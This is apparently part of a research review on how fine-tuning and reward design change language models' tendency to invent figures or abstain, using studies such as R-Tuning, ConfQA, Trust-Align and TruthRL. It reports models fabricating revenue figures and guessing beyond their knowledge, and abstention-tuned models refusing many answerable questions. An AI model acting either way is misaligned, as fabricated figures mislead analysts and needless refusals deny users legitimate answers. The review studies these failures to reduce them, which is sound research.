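### Weak points in the financial experiment

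The detection program makes mistakes, but few on texts without currency amounts. Two people independently checked the models' summaries of 50 texts. Their judgments about currency amounts agreed closely overall and completely on the texts without amounts. Where the two agreed, the program had missed 1 of 88 inventions and wrongly flagged 7 of 54 sound summaries. In six of those seven, the original model had correctly copied an amount from a filing. Li and Liu attribute the 35 percent in the last row of the table to such false flags. Texts without amounts give the cleanest comparison because they contain no amounts to copy.

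Some of the published rates are inconsistent. The numeracy-tuned model's overall rate is 98 percent in the abstract but 90.8 percent in the tables. The original model's overall rate is 5.4 percent in some tables and 5.8 percent in another, while the counts for the separate groups add up to 15 of 240, or 6.3 percent. The counts for the texts without amounts are consistent across tables.

The claim that numeracy training makes models invent more has a more serious problem. The overall rate rose from 82.5 to 90.8 percent, but the entire rise came from synthetic texts that contain amounts, where the number of flagged summaries went from 47 to 76 out of 80. On texts without amounts, the rate fell from 96.7 to 90.0 percent. So when figures were missing, the extra training helped slightly or made no difference. The numeracy-tuned model had also studied 500 questions about financial concepts, so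 the calculations may not be the only cause of the increase on the other texts.

The numeracy-tuned model had 3.5 times as many training examples as the language-tuned one, which might itself have changed its behavior. To check, Li and Liu trained another model on 3,500 examples of the language tasks alone. The program flagged 64.6 percent of its summaries, a smaller share than for either of the other models, and they concluded that the kind of data matters rather than the volume.

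This control is weaker than it sounds because, in all 27 synthetic cases that the paper reports, the new model repeated one sentence pattern until it ran out of space, which left little room for invented amounts. Li and Liu acknowledge that this lowered the model's score but maintain that it did not affect the 26-point gap between this model and the numeracy-tuned one. However, the gap is measured from that lowered score, so it is probably too large. The effect of training on more examples remains unsettled, but adding more of the same kind did not bring untraceable amounts back down to the original model's level, since nearly two thirds of the summaries still contained one.

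The training material was synthetic, and the real filings were used only for testing. The paper does not establish whether the target summaries contained amounts that were missing from their inputs. If they did, the models copied a fault in the examples. If not, the models learned that financial summaries contain amounts and included them even when the input had none. The second possibility is more worrying for a developer, because checking each training pair for accuracy would not prevent it.

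The task also differs from answering a question with retrieved documents, because nobody asked the models for a revenue figure and a good summary can leave it out. The original model therefore never had to admit a gap, so its 0.8 percent fabrication rate does not measure abstention. It would probably invent figures more often if an analyst asked it directly for the number. The experiment measures how often the models fabricate figures, and a drop in the answering threshold is an inference from that rate.

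Finally, the test used only one small model. Li and Liu suggest that fine-tuning might make larger models less prone to inventing amounts than it made this one, or that larger models might invent amounts that suit the company better and are harder to catch. None of these weaknesses could plausibly explain a rise from 1 to 116 summaries out of 120, but they make it less certain that the result applies to a large model that answers questions from retrieved text.

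### Training on facts the model did not have

Simple factual questions give researchers more control, because they can first find out what a model knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time collecting its most probable answer and 16 sampled ones. If none of these answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, always using the true answer as the target.

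The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (*N*_known / *N*) − 8.3 × (*N*_unknown / *N*).

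Accuracy is in percent, *N* is the size of the training set, and the other two terms count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half of the training facts are unknown, learning all the unknown ones lowers accuracy by about 4 points. The drop could be much larger for individual groups of facts. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6 percent of the best-known test questions correctly at the early stopping point, and 55.8 percent after 50 passes through the training data.

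The damage extended to kinds of questions that the training never covered. For example, learning where places are could make a model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support.

They mainly measured accuracy, but one result bears on abstention. After training on a half-unknown set, the model answered 100 percent of the test questions, whether training stopped early or ran to the end. Its accuracy was 43.0 percent with early stopping and 38.8 percent at the end of training. Stopping early therefore preserved some knowledge but did not make the model decline any questions.

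Kang and colleagues tested their hypothesis that a model guesses blindly on an unfamiliar question, basing the guess on the target answers in its unfamiliar training examples. They fine-tuned two models on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, half the time each. Both models favored the correct answer on familiar test questions. As the questions grew less familiar, the first model drifted toward an even spread over the four letters and the second toward half B and half C. Because the training was otherwise the same, the unfamiliar examples must have determined how the models guessed.

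The same held for open trivia questions with true answers as targets, where the model gave wrong answers more often as the questions became less familiar. It also seems to hold for the amount of detail. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a model trained on detailed biographies answered a question about Edith Wilson, a former American first lady, in several sentences and named the wrong husband. A model trained on biographies without the unfamiliar details wrote only that she was a former first lady. If the finance examples taught a model to state revenue, growth and cash flow every time, a blind guess would probably look something like "USD 1011 million".

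Both teams also replaced some training answers with "I don't know" and measured how often the models then declined. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested whether a model's refusals also depend on how much of the remaining training answers it already knew. They took general-purpose training conversations, split each response into separate claims, and asked Qwen3 4B, a small base model, several differently worded questions about each factual claim to see whether it could recall it. They then made three training sets with the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. Only the share of known claims within the answers was meant to differ. Afterwards they asked each model for 500 biographies:

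| Known share of factual claims in training answers | Refusals (of 500) | Supported claims in the biographies written | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

This is the most direct evidence that training a model on answers beyond its knowledge makes it less likely to decline. All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but those refusals had almost no effect on the two models whose training answers included unknown claims. The model trained on the unedited responses refused only 4 times out of 500, although the base model could recall about 79 percent of the factual claims in them. Apparently, a training set can be mostly within a model's knowledge and still train it to answer nearly everything.

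By refusing more, the most cautious model produced fewer supported claims, 2,679 in total against 4,268 for the model trained on the even mixture. All three sets contained refusals, so they were not strictly answer-only, and the answers in the all-known set were somewhat longer. Becker and colleagues tested one small model, which wrote the biographies from memory, whereas a RAG system would have given it documents.

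### Interference, or a habit of answering

Schulman and Goldberg explained such results by behavior cloning, in which a model that imitates answers it could not have known learns to answer even when it doesn't know. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue for a different cause. They repeated the earlier experiment, from a paper Gekhman also co-wrote, on newer open models with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other facts that the model had known before fine-tuning peaked at 93 percent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they trained on known facts alone, accuracy stayed near 96 percent.

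They reduced the loss with self-distillation. First they trained the model for one pass on known facts and froze a copy of it. Then they trained on everything with the loss

*L* = *L*_task + *λ* *L*_distill,

where *L*_task is the usual loss and *L*_distill measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy. With *λ* = 1, the decline shrank from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many of the new facts. Penalizing changes to the weights themselves worked much less well. The method also helped on 15,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, where it cut the loss of factual accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7.

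To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model the countries of invented places. Some had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Behavior cloning, as they interpret it, would cause similar harm with both, because the model is practicing answering questions about things it has never encountered. Training on a million places with name-like labels lowered the model's accuracy on facts it had known by 39 points, while training on codes lowered it by between 0 and 4 points at every scale. Names that mixed real fragments with code caused losses in between. With 10,000 new facts, the loss rose from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the names became more like real ones.

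Their explanation is interference. A model represents similar names by similar vectors, so a change to the answer for one name also affects its neighbors. To a first approximation, one training step on the fact that place *j* is in country *a* changes the model's score for country *y* as the answer for another place *h* by

*η* ⟨*u_y*, *u_a* − *ū*⟩ × ⟨*k_j*, *k_h*⟩.

Here *η* is the learning rate, *u_y* and *u_a* are the model's output vectors for the two countries, *ū* is the average output vector under the model's current prediction, and *k_j* and *k_h* are the vectors for the two place names. The last factor is large when the model represents the names similarly. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also shifts the model's prediction for Milan toward Greece, while learning that Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece barely changes it.

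This is good evidence about why models lose facts, and it weakens the earlier argument from damage to unrelated questions, since names can overlap even when the questions are about different things. It is much weaker evidence against behavior cloning as the source of invented figures, because Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model got right before fine-tuning, while the behavior-cloning account mainly concerns questions that the model could never answer. A model might keep every fact it had and still invent a revenue figure for Northmere. It might also learn to answer questions about odd codes without doing the same for ordinary names, in which case the behavior-cloning account would not predict equal harm.

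For the same reason, the fall from 15 points to 2 does not mean that self-distillation removes most invented figures. The frozen copy has just finished training in which every question gets an answer, so keeping the model close to it would also preserve the tendency to answer every question.

A comparison between two of the experiments also suggests that the problems are separate, and that a method that protects stored knowledge may not keep a model from inventing amounts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only a model's attention layers, it learned about 1 percent of the new facts and kept its accuracy on old ones at 93 percent. Li and Liu also fine-tuned only attention layers, using small added sets of weights, and their models put invented amounts into nearly every summary of a text that contained none. The comparison is only suggestive because the models, tasks and training methods differ.

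### Medical questions and software manuals

Two further experiments used material closer to professional work. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* reported that models keep an internal signal of ignorance after fine-tuning. One of the models it tested was a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on multiple-choice medical questions. The researchers looked for neurons that are important for admitting ignorance but matter little for the medical task, and reset the ones that fine-tuning had changed most to their earlier values, with a small correction. Averaged over five tests, the gap between the model's refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions widened from about 35 to 46 percentage points, and its medical accuracy hardly changed.

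Because the reset reverses part of the fine-tuning, this supports the view that the training had suppressed refusals the model could otherwise give. However, the model was a poor stand-in for a working medical system, because it was only about 10 percent accurate on the medical task and had no documents to consult.

In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal, S and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,260 questions and answers documenting a software library called Lamini. Most of the test questions closely resembled ones from training, yet 18 percent of the responses were wrong. Another 38 percent were right but contained extra details. Responses averaged 86 words, compared with 48 for the reference answers. When asked whether Lamini could handle audio and video, the model answered yes, but according to the reference answer, the library was not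 designed to process video directly.

The model did worst on functions whose names do not reveal their purpose. It described 3 of 16 correctly, and when given descriptions of those three and asked for their names, it got none right. It correctly described 20 of 23 functions with self-explanatory names, such as "cancel_job". It had apparently learned the style of the documentation and was inferring much of the content from the names.

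Porwal and colleagues did not test the model before fine-tuning, so its long answers may come from the original chat model. They also did not count how often it said it did not know. The experiment shows that a model can still have many gaps in its knowledge after domain training and fill them with fluent text, but it does not show that the training made the model more likely to do so.

### What professional records leave out

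Neither of these data sets consists of records that practitioners made in their work. A limited search found no controlled experiment that fine-tuned a model on such records and then measured how often it flagged a missing figure, though one may exist. For now, the effect of fine-tuning on such records can only be inferred from the experiments above.

People who write records usually have the figures they need. When they can't find a number, they usually call someone, delay the document or don't write it, so past records show very little of what experts do without the facts.

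Suppose a developer makes 1,000 training pairs whose prompts don't support a figure. The target is a number in 970 of them and "not reported" in the other 30. If nothing in the prompts distinguishes the two groups, the model minimizes its loss by giving a number with a probability of 97 percent. If the blind-guess hypothesis is right, it would do much the same when asked for Northmere's revenue. Greedy decoding could increase the share of invented figures, because it would always choose a number unless the 97 percent were split among so many first tokens that each had a probability below 3 percent.

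Some kinds of record mention gaps far more often than others. A laboratory report may state that a sample was unsuitable for testing, and a table in a review of clinical trials may have "not reported" in many of its cells. Training on such records could teach a model to say when a figure is missing instead of always supplying one, especially if the prompt shows the gap. For example, a trial report that gives no dose, paired with the table entry "not reported", shows the model an expert noticing a missing figure. Real examples could therefore make a model more or less cautious depending on the profession they come from, and it would be worth counting the share of entries that mention gaps before training starts.

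Even these entries are risky if the training prompt contains only a few passages from the trial report. The person who wrote "not reported" had read the whole report and was making a claim about it, but the model learns to make that claim without the evidence. Asked for Northmere's revenue, it would answer "The company did not report its revenue", which is a premise denial. A developer could avoid this by rewriting the target to refer to the passages supplied, as in "These documents do not give the revenue."

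A developer can also remove training pairs whose figures neither appear in the prompt nor follow from it. Becker and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Thulke and colleagues in which a RAG system's answers became more faithful to the retrieved text after unfaithful training examples were removed. This supports the idea that unsupported targets do harm, although faithfulness is not the same as abstention. After such filtering, every training prompt contains its answer, so the model still gets no practice with prompts that don't.

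## Controlled tests of fine-tuning that teaches a model to say it does not know

To train a model to handle missing information, a developer has to add examples whose target response is an abstention. Models trained this way usually abstain more. It is harder to establish whether they abstain on the right questions, because a model that refuses more questions of every kind will also invent fewer figures.

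### From wrong answers to training targets

Much of this work builds on R-Tuning, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. In the form that Zhou and colleagues used, it has four steps:

1. Ask the model many questions whose answers the developer knows.
2. Mark each response right or wrong.
3. Keep the true answer as the training target where the model was right, and use "I don't know" where it was wrong.
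4. Fine-tune the model on all the pairs.

The first two steps produce a list of questions that the model cannot answer, which Goldberg thought developers lacked. Each list fits only one model, because a more knowledgeable model would answer some of those questions correctly and should not be trained to refuse them.

*ConfQA* (2025), by researchers at Meta, describes another form of R-Tuning, in which each training answer ends with "I am sure" or "I am unsure" and the software discards any answer the model marks unsure. The researchers suspect that this form still trains the model on true answers it didn't know, and that this is why the model lost so many correct answers in their comparison.

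For their own method, the researchers drew 3,000 questions from DBpedia, a public database of facts. Each question asked about one attribute of one thing, and the set was divided evenly among well-known, moderately known and obscure subjects. Llama 3.1 70B answered the questions, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B checked its answers against the correct ones. Where the 70B model was wrong, the researchers replaced the whole answer in the training data with "I am unsure about the answer". They also added "Answer only if you are confident" to each training prompt. They trained the 70B model for a single pass through the data.

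### The same questions with two sets of targets

The Meta team also trained a version on DBpedia questions with the true answer as every target, which is answer-only fine-tuning. Setting it beside the main version shows what the targets do when the model and the source of the questions stay the same. These are the results on four sets of test questions, with the sentence about confidence in the prompt:

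| Test questions | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | None | 47.0% | 26.2% | 26.8% |
| | Answers only | 48.0% | 49.2% | 2.8% |
| | Answers and "unsure" | 31.5% | 5.2% | 63.3% |
| IMDb (films) | None | 40.7% | 23.2% | 36.2% |
| | Answers only | 41.2% | 54.5% | 4.3% |
| | Answers and "unsure" | 32.5% | 4.2% | 63.3% |
| SimpleQA (general facts) | None | 16.8% | 35.2% | 48.0% |
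| | Answers only | 17.8% | 68.4% | 13.7% |
| | Answers and "unsure" | 4.9% | 2.1% | 93.1% |
| CRAG (five fields) | None | 57.5% | 20.2% | 22.3% |
| | Answers only | 53.7% | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| | Answers and "unsure" | 39.4% | 4.4% | 56.2% |

On the DBpedia questions, answer-only training reduced abstentions by 24 percentage points. Right answers rose by 1 point and wrong ones by 23. The model had been declining questions it could not answer, and the training taught it to guess at them, even though every target answer was correct and the prompt told the model to answer only if confident. This is about as direct a refutation as a test without documents could give of the belief that real examples make a model readier to admit a gap.

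Abstention training had the opposite effect. On CRAG it reduced wrong answers by 15.8 points and right answers by 18.1, so the model got slightly worse if a wrong answer is penalized only as much as a right one is rewarded. On SimpleQA it reduced wrong answers by 33.1 points and right answers by 11.9, a much better trade-off, but the model then answered hardly any questions.

The Meta team reports that wrong answers fell from between 20 and 40 percent to under 5 percent, which is true of every dataset except DBpedia. The fall depends heavily on the added sentence. Without it, the tuned model was wrong on 17.5 percent of the DBpedia questions and 23.4 percent of the CRAG questions, compared with 25.7 percent for the untuned model on CRAG. The sentence also did little without the training, and on DBpedia it did not change the untuned model's rate of wrong answers. The model seems to have learned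 to be cautious mainly when the prompt includes that sentence. A developer who trained a model this way and later rewrote the prompt could lose most of the benefit without noticing.

The relabeling rule also affects how cautious the model becomes. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues proposed a stricter rule that keeps the answer to a question only if the model answers it correctly and consistently. The Meta team's version required agreement in at least four of five tries. The resulting model got only 1.5 percent of the DBpedia questions wrong, but it got only 17.0 percent right, and it declined to answer 99.1 percent of SimpleQA questions.

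### Refusing more, or refusing better

Abstention training can raise a model's threshold for answering, so that it declines more questions of every kind. Separately, it can improve the model's ability to tell which questions it can answer, and only this second effect reduces invented figures without also reducing correct answers.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, offers a way to separate the two. Suppose a model's confidence varies from question to question along a bell curve, with one curve for answerable questions and a lower one for unanswerable questions. The model abstains whenever its confidence falls below the threshold. Let *H* be the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains, and *F* the share of answerable ones. If the curves have the same width, the distance between their centers, in standard deviations, is

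*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that abstains on 50 percent of unanswerable questions and 16 percent of answerable ones has a *d′* of 0 − (−1) = 1. Moving the threshold changes *H* and *F* together and leaves *d′* alone.

Thakur and colleagues tested three models that other teams had trained to abstain, and compared each with the Qwen2.5 model it came from. Song and colleagues had trained two of them, Trust-Align 3B and 7B, on preferences between responses, to answer only from retrieved documents. Zhai and colleagues had trained Abstain-R1 3B by reinforcement learning to say "I don't know" and to state what information is missing. All received the *Minecraft* questions described earlier, with one retrieval. Turning the published rates into numbers of questions, and calculating *d′* from them, gives:

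| Model | Abstained on 300 unanswerable questions | Abstained on 700 answerable questions | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 107 | 17 | 1.6 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 268 | 395 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 171 | 30 | 1.9 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 269 | 401 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B with Abstain-R1's prompt | 227 | 169 | 1.4 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 263 | 188 | 1.8 |

(The figures of 17 and 30 are estimates, from dividing each model's overall accuracy by its accuracy on the questions it attempted.)

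Trust-Align 3B raised correct abstention from 35.7 to 89.3 percent, but it also abstained unnecessarily more often. It made 161 more correct abstentions than the original model and about 378 more unnecessary ones. It attempted only 43.6 percent of the answerable questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 49.1 to 22.7 percent.

The drop in *d′* suggests that both Trust-Align models became worse at telling the two kinds of question apart. The exact size of the drop is unreliable, because the calculation assumes equal bell curves and small errors in a rate as low as 2.4 percent affect it noticeably. Thakur and colleagues used a different method and reached a milder conclusion. They compared the three tuned models with the frontier formed by the best combinations of the two rates among their other models, and found that fine-tuning moved models along this frontier but not beyond it.

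Trust-Align 3B declined 395 of the 700 answerable questions. For 91 percent of the 700, the five retrieved chunks included the one from which the question was written, so only about 63 questions lacked it. Trust-Align learned to rely on documents alone, while the benchmark also accepts answers from a model's own knowledge. This difference could explain some of the refusals, but it cannot explain most of them.

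Trust-Align 3B also did not single out the hard questions to decline. The other models in the study averaged 65.7 percent accuracy on the 395 questions it declined, close to their 68.5 percent on the full set. The original Qwen model scored 43.2 percent on them, a little below its 49.1 percent overall. On the questions Trust-Align 3B attempted, it was about as accurate as the original model had been across all its attempts (52.2 against 50.3 percent).

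The trade-off may still be worthwhile for someone worried about wrong answers. If each half mark counts as half a right answer, the original 3B model gave about 344 right answers and 532 wrong or unsupported ones over the 1,000 questions, while Trust-Align 3B gave 159 and 178. Trust-Align 3B gave up 185 right answers to avoid 354 bad ones, which raises the total score if each bad answer loses more than about 0.52 points. Under the scoring rule that deducts *t*/(1 − *t*), this penalty corresponds to a required confidence of only 34 percent. A hospital would surely require more confidence than that in an answer about a dose.

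But refusing at random would also have been worthwhile under the same or nearly the same conditions. If a developer had replaced randomly chosen responses from the original model with "I don't know" until the refusals matched Trust-Align's total, about 132 right answers and 205 bad ones would have remained. Trust-Align did better than random refusal by about 27 questions out of 1,000.

Abstain-R1 did better. Zhai and colleagues trained it with its own prompt template, and Thakur and colleagues ran the untrained Qwen model with the same template, which separates the effect of the prompt from that of the training. The template alone raised correct abstention from 35.7 to 75.7 percent, and training added another 12 points. The prompt therefore produced about three quarters of the improvement, mostly by making the model more cautious with every question. Training added 36 correct abstentions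 and only about 20 unnecessary ones, so it modestly improved the model's ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Abstain-R1's accuracy on the answerable questions was 44.9 percent, compared with 49.1 percent for Qwen under the usual prompt.

### Training with the retrieved passages in the prompt

The model answered from memory in all four test sets of the Meta team's comparison, although three of them differ from DBpedia in subject. By contrast, the analyst's system fills the prompt with text about Northmere Foods, and the model has to detect that the text doesn't include the company's revenue.

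Joren and colleagues tried to teach models to say they don't know, using the training sets mentioned earlier. Some of these sets had "I don't know" in place of 400 of their 2,000 answers. The team chose the 400 at random for one set, and for another chose only questions whose context their automatic rater had labeled insufficient. The share of right answers mostly rose after training, but the tuned models abstained less often than the untuned model did with the same kind of documents. They also still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. In a talk in February 2025, the team said that fine-tuning "does not really work", though they list better fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among the open questions.

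The random set was unlikely to succeed, because it taught the model to abstain on one question in five without any sign of which. The failure of the other set is more surprising, because its abstentions were on questions with insufficient context. It may have failed because it also taught the model to answer many other questions of that kind. If 55.4 percent of the training questions had insufficient context, as in Musique, then about 708 of those 1,108 questions still had an answer as their target. A model that learned this set perfectly would answer 64 percent of the time when the context was insufficient. This is a conjecture, since the true proportion may differ, but a developer can avoid the problem by relabeling every example with insufficient context instead of a fixed number.

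Zhou and colleagues varied the passages as well as the targets. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B in several ways, always on the same questions:

- R-Tuning, with the targets described above.
- Training with unhelpful passages only. The target was the answer if the model knew it from memory and "I don't know" if it didn't.
- Training with helpful and unhelpful passages together, where the target was always the answer.
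- A combination of the last two sets.

They then tested each model with ten passages that resembled the question but did not answer it. The last column comes from another test, in which one of the ten passages did contain the answer:

| Training | Refused questions it knew | Wrong on questions it knew | Refused questions it did not know | Overall accuracy with one helpful passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
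| None | 35.5% | 50.0% | 37% | 86.3% |
| R-Tuning | 67.8% | 18.4% | 76% | 83.0% |
| Unhelpful passages, with abstentions | 27.0% | 15.8% | 58% | 78.7% |
| Mixed passages, always an answer | 0% | 30.9% | 0% | 82.0% |
| Combination | 2.0% | 29.6% | 10% | 82.7% |

(The fourth column follows from the published refusal rates. Overall accuracy counts right answers and proper refusals.)

R-Tuning doubled refusals of both kinds, so it mainly made the model more cautious. The R-Tuned model refused 19 percent of all questions without any passages and 72 percent with ten useless passages, so its refusals did not depend only on what it knew. It also knew less, or recalled less. Even without passages, it gave wrong answers to 33.6 percent of the questions that the original model could answer, up from 21.7 percent.

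The fourth row also tests answer-only fine-tuning directly, but with documents. Every training prompt contained a helpful passage and every target gave the answer, as in a typical set of domain examples after careful filtering. When none of the passages helped, the original model refused 36 percent of all the questions and the tuned model refused none. The tuned model was also better at ignoring distracting text and answered 69 percent of the questions it knew, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have thought the training had worked. An analyst whose documents lack the revenue figure needs the model to decline to answer, and this training removed that response.

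Training on unhelpful passages gave the best balance when no passage held the answer. The model became more likely to refuse questions it did not know the answer to and less likely to refuse those it did. But because the passages never helped in training, it had learned to rely on its memory and ignore them. When one passage did contain the answer, it still refused 23 percent of the questions. Such a model might decline to report Northmere's revenue even when given the right table, because it had no knowledge of Northmere from training.

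The combined set covered every combination of whether the model had the knowledge in memory and whether the passages contained the answer, with abstention as the target only when both were missing. Yet the model trained on it refused only 6 percent of questions when no passage helped. Zhou and colleagues used the same questions in both parts, so combining them probably halved the share of abstention targets, which may have been enough to make the model favour answering again.

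The share of abstentions in training therefore matters, but these tests do not establish a safe proportion. Joren and colleagues used 20 percent, and their model abstained less often than before. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, about 15 percent of the training answers were refusals, which had almost no effect unless the model already knew the claims in the other answers. The Meta team changed the training target to "unsure" wherever the model answered incorrectly. Their untuned model answered 52 percent of DBpedia test questions correctly under the ordinary prompt, so nearly half of its training targets may have been "unsure", and the model became very cautious.

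Adding ordinary answers to the training data can also increase abstention. When the Meta team added 10,000 general instruction-following examples to their 3,000 questions, the model abstained on 76.7 percent of the DBpedia questions, up from 63.3 percent, and got fewer right. They suspect that the two kinds of example interfered with each other. Few of the added examples were short factual questions, which may be why they did not teach the model to guess.

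### What rewards do to abstention

Reinforcement learning needs no list of relabeled questions, because it scores the model's own responses. Developers commonly reward only correct answers.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved models' performance on reasoning tests but made them less likely to refuse unanswerable questions, because the rewards did not discourage overconfident answers. The paper also suggests that the data developers use to build rewards may contain few refusals.

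A worked example shows the mechanism. Many developers use GRPO, which rescales each reward *r* within a group of responses to the same question:

advantage = (*r* − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, and that the model responds to a question eight times, with two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention. The average reward is 0.25, so the abstention and the wrong answers all fall 0.25 below it. If none of the eight is right, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. This reward therefore makes abstention less likely whenever the group contains a right answer, and never makes it more likely. In the experiments of *TruthRL* (2025), this kind of binary reward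 quickly drove abstention to nearly zero.

*TruthRL* instead uses a three-way reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For the same group of two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, the average reward is now (2 − 5)/8 = −0.375, so the abstention's 0 is above average. With five right and two wrong, the average is +0.375 and the abstention is below it. In general, this reward encourages abstention on a question when wrong answers outnumber right ones, and discourages it in the opposite case.

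Models trained with the three-way reward kept a meaningful level of abstention. *TruthRL* also reports that abstention rose during training in groups of responses where the reward favored it, and fell in groups that included at least one right answer. This is consistent with a model learning to distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't, since a general increase in caution would have raised abstention in both.

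Under the three-way reward, a penalty of 1 point sets the answering threshold at 50 percent, so even a perfectly trained model would state a missing dose if it thought its guess had a 55 percent chance of being right. A larger penalty should raise the threshold, but Che and colleagues found that a very high one can make a model refuse nearly everything, and that rescaling within groups can cancel the larger penalty's effect on the threshold. A developer who wants the model to answer only when it is at least 90 percent confident may have to apply that threshold after training.

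Training with rewards also requires questions that the model should decline to answer. If the passages in every training prompt contain the answer, a competent model will nearly always do better by answering, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* adds synthetic mathematics problems that have no answer to the training data, and reports that this reduced the decline in refusals that such training causes. A problem of this kind might give a company's growth rate and ask for its new revenue without stating the old revenue, which is the same problem the analyst faces.

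Abstain-R1 is the only tuned model in the *Minecraft* comparison that became better at distinguishing questions, and the only one trained using reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. One model on one benchmark cannot show that this method caused the improvement. The model's training data and its instruction to name the missing information may have mattered just as much.

### Leaving the decision to a separate step

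After disappointing results with fine-tuning, Joren and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained a much smaller model to filter its answers. The smaller model is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. Its inputs are the language model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right and a label for whether the context is sufficient. The system shows the answer only if the resulting score is above a threshold.

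Models often answer correctly even when the context is insufficient, so suppressing every answer in that situation would discard correct ones. Combining confidence with the sufficiency label raised the share of correct answers among those shown by 2 to 10 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Gemma. On Musique with Gemma, the combined method gave the sufficiency label no weight and did no better than confidence alone. The team attributes this to Gemma's low accuracy there, which meant that confidence identified most of the errors.

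The main advantage is that a developer can change the threshold in a minute, for instance by setting it higher for doses than for opening hours, while changing a fine-tuned threshold requires another round of training. For missing figures, the developer could also have the system abstain whenever the sufficiency label is negative, regardless of the model's confidence. The objection that this loses right answers is weaker for revenue figures, which a model seldom guesses correctly.

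Zhou and colleagues combined fine-tuning with a separate system that measures how consistent the model's answers are without passages and how much that consistency changes when passages are added. The system uses these measurements to estimate whether the knowledge is in the model, the passages or neither, and it can abstain only if the knowledge is in neither. With ten unhelpful passages, this raised the overall accuracy of the model trained on unhelpful passages from 62.0 to 72.9 percent and reduced its refusals of questions it could answer from 27.0 to 17.6 percent. A plain confidence threshold also raised accuracy, to 67.3 percent, but increased those refusals to 46.2 percent.

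The method requires sampling many responses to each question, with and without passages, and the researchers tuned its thresholds on similar questions. It also shows that the confidence of some tuned models contained information that their refusals did not reflect. The model trained only on helpful passages, which always answered, reached 69.7 percent overall accuracy once the separate step handled abstention.

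### From one field to another, and to numbers

The Meta team's results are encouraging for companies that want a model trained to abstain on one subject, such as accounting, to abstain on others, such as contracts. Training on DBpedia questions alone reduced wrong answers about films, on general trivia and across the five fields in CRAG. It also affected longer answers. When asked for 183 biographies without the added sentence about confidence, the tuned model declined to write 12.6 percent of them, and the share of supported claims rose from 35.4 to 42.0 percent. Its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, hardly changed.

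The choice of training questions made a great difference, however. After the team applied their own recipe to MMLU questions, the model declined 89.8 percent of DBpedia questions and 92.7 percent of CRAG questions. R-Tuning on MMLU cut wrong answers on DBpedia from 26.0 to 8.3 percent but raised them on SimpleQA from 35.9 to 41.7 percent. Training may make a model cautious in general or carry over very little to a new field, and a developer cannot tell which without testing the model on questions from that field.

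Switching from answering from memory to answering from documents is a bigger change for a model than switching subjects. Trust-Align used documents in training, and the resulting models refused too often on a new document collection. Models trained with Abstain-R1, which used no documents, did better. Zhou and colleagues also applied R-Tuning without passages, and it led to far too many refusals once passages were added. Three methods are too few to establish a pattern, but none of these results suggests that a developer can skip training examples with insufficient context.

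The Meta team built a system around their tuned model. When the model is unsure, or the question concerns facts that change over time, the system searches the web and passes the results to the original Llama 3.1 70B, which writes the answer. This works well on SimpleQA, where 77.2 percent of answers were right and 11.5 percent wrong. On CRAG, 23.5 percent were wrong, compared with 4.4 percent for the tuned model answering alone. The tuned model's training in caution did not carry over to the original model, which wrote the answers from the search results. If asked about Northmere, the tuned model would probably say that it was unsure, and the system would then pass three chunks about frozen meals and growth to the original model.

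There is little evidence about numbers in particular. The Meta team's main results do not separate figures from names, and neither do Thakur and colleagues' results for the tuned models. The recipe is also difficult to apply to numbers, because it has to mark each of the model's answers right or wrong. If the true revenue is $48.6 million and the model answers $49 million, a strict marker would replace the target with "I don't know", while a lenient one would keep the figure and teach the model that a near guess is acceptable. The safest tolerance depends on the use, since rounding that is harmless in a conversation about a food company could matter in a prescription.

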